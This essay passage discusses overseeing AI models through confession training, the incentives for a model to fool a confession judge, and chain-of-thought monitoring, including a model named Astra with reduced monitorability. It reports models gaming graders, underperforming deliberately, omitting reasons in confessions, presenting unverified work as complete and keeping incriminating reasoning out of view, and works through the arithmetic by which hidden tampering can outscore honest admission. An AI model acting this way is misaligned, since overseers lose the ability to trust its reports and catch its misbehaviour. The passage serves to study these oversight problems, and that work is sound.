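Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. If it broke its instructions in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 11% of those violations. OpenAI found that most of these failures came from confusion, such as not noticing a mistake.

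For the vault, the most important fact about the reward is that the judge has no independent record of whether the model broke its instructions. It receives only the request, the answer and the confession, and assesses whether the confession is convincing. The reward therefore goes to whatever confession the judge accepts, just as the reward in the impossibility proof goes to whatever matches the evaluator.

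Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, accept that models could fool the judge, but argue that telling the truth will usually be easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a cheat, so cheating gets more reward on average. If the model then denies cheating, it may again have a 50% chance of fooling the judge. But it can also admit the cheating and point to the lines of code that prove it. If the judge accepts this evidence more than half the time, admitting the cheating gets more reward on average than denying it.

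An experiment with a weak judge supports this argument. The researchers asked a model for texts with an exact number of words in each sentence, and used a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after a sentence whatever its real length, and the judge became worse at noticing failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. This is encouraging because the reward came from a judge that the model had already learned to fool. However, even a weak judge can easily check a miscount once the model admits it, but it couldn't easily check an admission in the vault's hardest cases.

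In an online discussion of the work, a reader put this objection to Barak and colleagues in terms of ELK. The dangerous case is an AI that does something wrong that people would hardly notice, then confesses only what a person would have found from the easily measured signs. The judge can't easily refute a confession that nothing serious happened, because doing so means checking all the original work.

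The reader gave an example in which the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing some subtle tampering but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it wrong. If an accepted confession earns 1 point and a rejected one earns nothing, hiding the tampering earns 0.999 points on average and revealing it earns 0.95. The reader suggested a bonus for the most serious true admission. A bonus of 0.06 points would be enough to make revealing the tampering score higher on average than hiding it. If the judge had only a 20% chance of understanding the explanation, the bonus would have to be about 4 points, and at 1% it would have to be about 99. If the judge could never understand it, no bonus would help. A very large bonus would also reward a model for inventing serious violations that the judge might believe.

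One of the researchers replied that they were looking at giving the judge more computation than the model it judges, and at heavily penalising any tampering the model leaves out of its confession. More computation would help the judge understand explanations, but the penalty works only if the judge discovers the tampering. The researcher argued more convincingly that in borderline cases a model may not know whether it did the right thing, but can still learn to mention that the question arose.

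Another suggestion was to build tasks with subtle opportunities to cheat that the designers already know about. They could then reward the confession for matching what the model did, which would favour reporting the true state. This is close to ARC's idea of having a human operator tamper with the vault and label the result. In both cases, training can include only cheats that somebody knows about. A model might also learn to tell the planted opportunities from real ones.

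A more optimistic reader argued that a language model may already contain something like the character of a person who reports everything honestly, since it has learned to imitate many kinds of people. Training would then only need to strengthen this character, and a few wrong rewards wouldn't matter much. The reply was that anything that strengthens honest reporting also strengthens the simulation of a person who has read the transcript, so the outcome depends on which had the advantage at the start, and the confession experiments don't measure that.

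Confessions can also be accurate but incomplete. In a later round of training, Barak and colleagues found that the model became better at admitting most kinds of bad behaviour, but seemed to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well. It is harder for a judge to see the reason for a wrong answer than to see that the answer is wrong.

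### Reading the chain of thought

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer can have another model, the monitor, read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers.

Training treats a chain of thought differently from a confession. The usual reward depends on the result of the task, and METR praises OpenAI for not training models against what their chains of thought reveal. If that holds, training doesn't reward the reasoning for being true or for pleasing a monitor, and the model writes down whatever helps it with the task. In the vault, reading the chain of thought would be like finding the planner's working notes. If the planner had to work out on paper how to replay the recording,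 the recording would appear in the notes.

This avoids the main reason for expecting a human simulator, because nobody has trained the notes to match a viewer's answers. But the model isn't rewarded for writing complete notes either, and it can leave out anything it can work out without writing it down. The protection would also disappear if designers started rewarding models for reasoning that the monitor approved of, because that would train them to write notes that look good, whether or not the notes are accurate.

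The final answer can also be more misleading than the reasoning suggests. On impossible coding tasks, OpenAI found that monitors that read only the reasoning performed worse on Sol than on GPT-5.5. Sol's reasoning often described a broken tool as a temporary problem or included a plan to disclose it, but the final answer could still present unverified work as complete. An overseer therefore needs to compare the reasoning with the answer and the log.

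Chain-of-thought monitoring became less dependable with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer what a model is doing from its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's monitorability is lower than Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

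Most of the evidence that Astra can escape monitoring comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to try. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in apparently unrelated text. OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

Those two findings are hard to interpret together, at least if the flags came from a monitor that reads the reasoning, as OpenAI's judgements of Sol did. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitor flags 80 of them, then flags 40 of Astra's. Astra may have misbehaved in 50 tasks, with the monitor still catching 80%, or in 100, with the monitor catching only 40%. OpenAI also reports better results for Astra on tests of whether it respects security restrictions and stays within its authority, so some of the improvement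 is probably real, but we can't tell how much from the flags alone.

METR had anticipated this difficulty in its evaluation of Sol. It was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to find and report. But it wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks tests before a model's release can't settle whether they have, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out.

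Changes in how models work could make the written reasoning even less useful. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

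Confessions might still work after such a change, because they also worked in OpenAI's tests when the model wrote no chain of thought. But as Barak and colleagues point out, a model may answer every question in the confession honestly and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Free-form reasoning doesn't share this weakness. OpenAI concluded from the Astra results that it needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. Methods that read a model's activations are an obvious candidate.
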